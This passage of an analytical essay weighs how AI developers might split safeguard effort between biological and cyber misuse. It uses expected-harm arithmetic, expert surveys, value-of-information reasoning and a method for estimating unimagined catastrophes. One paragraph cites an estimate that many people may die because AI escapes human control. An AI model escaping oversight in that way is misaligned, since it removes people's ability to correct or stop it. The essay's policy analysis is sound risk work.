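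| Units on biology | Units on cyber | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | $5 billion + $20 billion = $25 billion |
| 3 | 1 | $10 billion + $10 billion = $20 billion |
| 2 | 2 | $20 billion + $5 billion = $25 billion |

Biological misuse should get more of the safeguard effort, but not all of it. If each unit of effort halves the remaining expected harm, a danger four times as large as another should get two more units, whatever the total budget, and one sixteen times as large should get four more. Errors in the estimates then matter less than they seem to, because overstating the biological harm tenfold would widen the gap by only about three units. The halving assumption fails where extra effort achieves almost nothing, such as when attackers can use another company's model.

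Expert surveys give some support for spreading effort across risks. Saeri and colleagues found that, if nobody added safeguards, experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and put deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a lower tier. But the survey counts an event that kills 50 people the same as one that kills 50 million, so it is weak evidence about expected harm.

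### Should better evidence come first?

Skeptics of ranking biological misuse highest want to fund better evidence before accepting burdensome safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes many biorisk tests for having opaque methods and results, and for arguably missing the physical obstacles that skeptics consider most important.

New evidence is valuable if it could change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, including lost use, and there is a 50% chance that AI helps novices. If it does, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of harm a year. Otherwise it prevents nothing. Adopting the safeguard now has an expected net benefit of $1.5 billion a year (0.5 × 5 − 1). If a perfect trial first showed whether the safeguard was needed, the expected net benefit would rise to $2 billion a year (0.5 × (5 − 1)), because the developer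 would avoid the cost in the half of cases where it wasn't.

The trial is therefore worth up to $500 million a year, far more than a laboratory study is likely to cost. But going without the safeguard for a year while waiting for the result would give up an expected $1.5 billion. On these numbers, the developer should adopt the safeguard now, pay for the trial, and drop the safeguard if the result is reassuring.

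The Active Site trial shows roughly how much forecasters learn from such evidence. Before they knew the results, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the probability of an outbreak between 0.005% and 1%. Afterward the median fell only slightly, but the range became much narrower. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. When they were asked to imagine a trial in which half of the participants completed the core tasks, they put the probability at 1.3%, so a different result could have changed their views much more.

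Some of the missing evidence, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, can't be obtained by spending more money. Righetti also lists the question of which viruses could cause an epidemic among the points with the weakest evidence. Research that settled this question might create the danger it was meant to assess.

### Do tiny probabilities justify anything?

For anyone who counts 10<sup>20</sup> future people, a safeguard with one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> of preventing human extinction would save 100,000 lives on average. At $3 million a life, that would justify spending $300 billion. But nobody can tell whether the chance is one in 10<sup>15</sup> or one in 10<sup>18</sup>, or whether the safeguard is slightly more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. Critics conclude that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any policy.

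It can even justify having fewer safeguards. Greenblatt thinks that the benefits of open-weight models probably outweigh the 100,000 deaths a year, because they help outside researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of the risks. Greenblatt expects perhaps 20% of humanity to die because AI escapes human control or for other reasons, which would be about 1.6 billion people. Open release would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to make up for a year of extra deaths, and nobody could measure so small an improvement. A commenter replied that safety researchers have barely used the largest open-weight models anyway. (Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, which would exact "a large tax in blood", and wants their developers to keep virology out of the training data.)

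Defenders of biological safeguards can reply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Righetti's yearly chances of 0.15% and 1.05% are within the range that ordinary safety policy deals with. American flood maps mark areas that have a 1% chance of flooding each year. The chance that one particular safeguard prevents an epidemic is smaller. If a company's improved filter achieved a hundredth of what the experts expected from the whole package, it would prevent an epidemic about once in 12,000 years, which is still far more likely than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. On the experts' figures, the whole package would save at least 850 lives a year, and that estimate doesn't rely on extinction or future generations.

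This reply works less well for people who do count future generations, because extinction then dominates their estimate again. They could ignore every probability below some cutoff, but any cutoff is arbitrary, and the result depends on how someone divides up a decision. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, a thousand safeguards that each have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster would be ignored, even though together they have a chance of about one in a thousand.

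### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

Estimates of expected harm can also be too low because they leave out some possible catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. No estimate can include the last kind. Analysts often neglect the imagined ones as well, because people tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past disaster can happen.

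Carpenter and colleagues give a formula for this error. Suppose that an imagined kind of catastrophe happens *λ* times a year and does *ξ* of harm on average, and that an analyst who studies only past events has a probability *π* of taking it into account anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate is too low by

$$(1 - \pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If the catastrophe happens once in 500 years and costs $1 trillion, and the analyst has a one in four chance of including it, the estimate is too low by $1.5 billion a year on average.

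Their remedy is to have one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and costly each would be. The groups then repeat the process with new stories. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bombing in Atlanta.

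Imagined scenarios can also make estimates too high, since there is no real event to check the estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues worry that "hyperanxious" estimates could lead a regulator to delay or prohibit useful AI. Keeping the underwriters independent of the storytellers is meant to reduce this danger. Analysts who have worked through many scenarios may also become too confident that they have thought of everything.

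The missing scenarios don't justify giving biology extra weight. People have been imagining engineered pandemics for decades, so the omissions may be larger for other kinds of misuse. The cyber estimates, for example, make no allowance for broken cryptography.

Nobody knows where an unimagined catastrophe would come from, so the possibility of one mainly favors safeguards that don't depend on a particular scenario. These include protecting models from theft, watching for unusual patterns of use, and staying able to withdraw a model quickly. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all three options.
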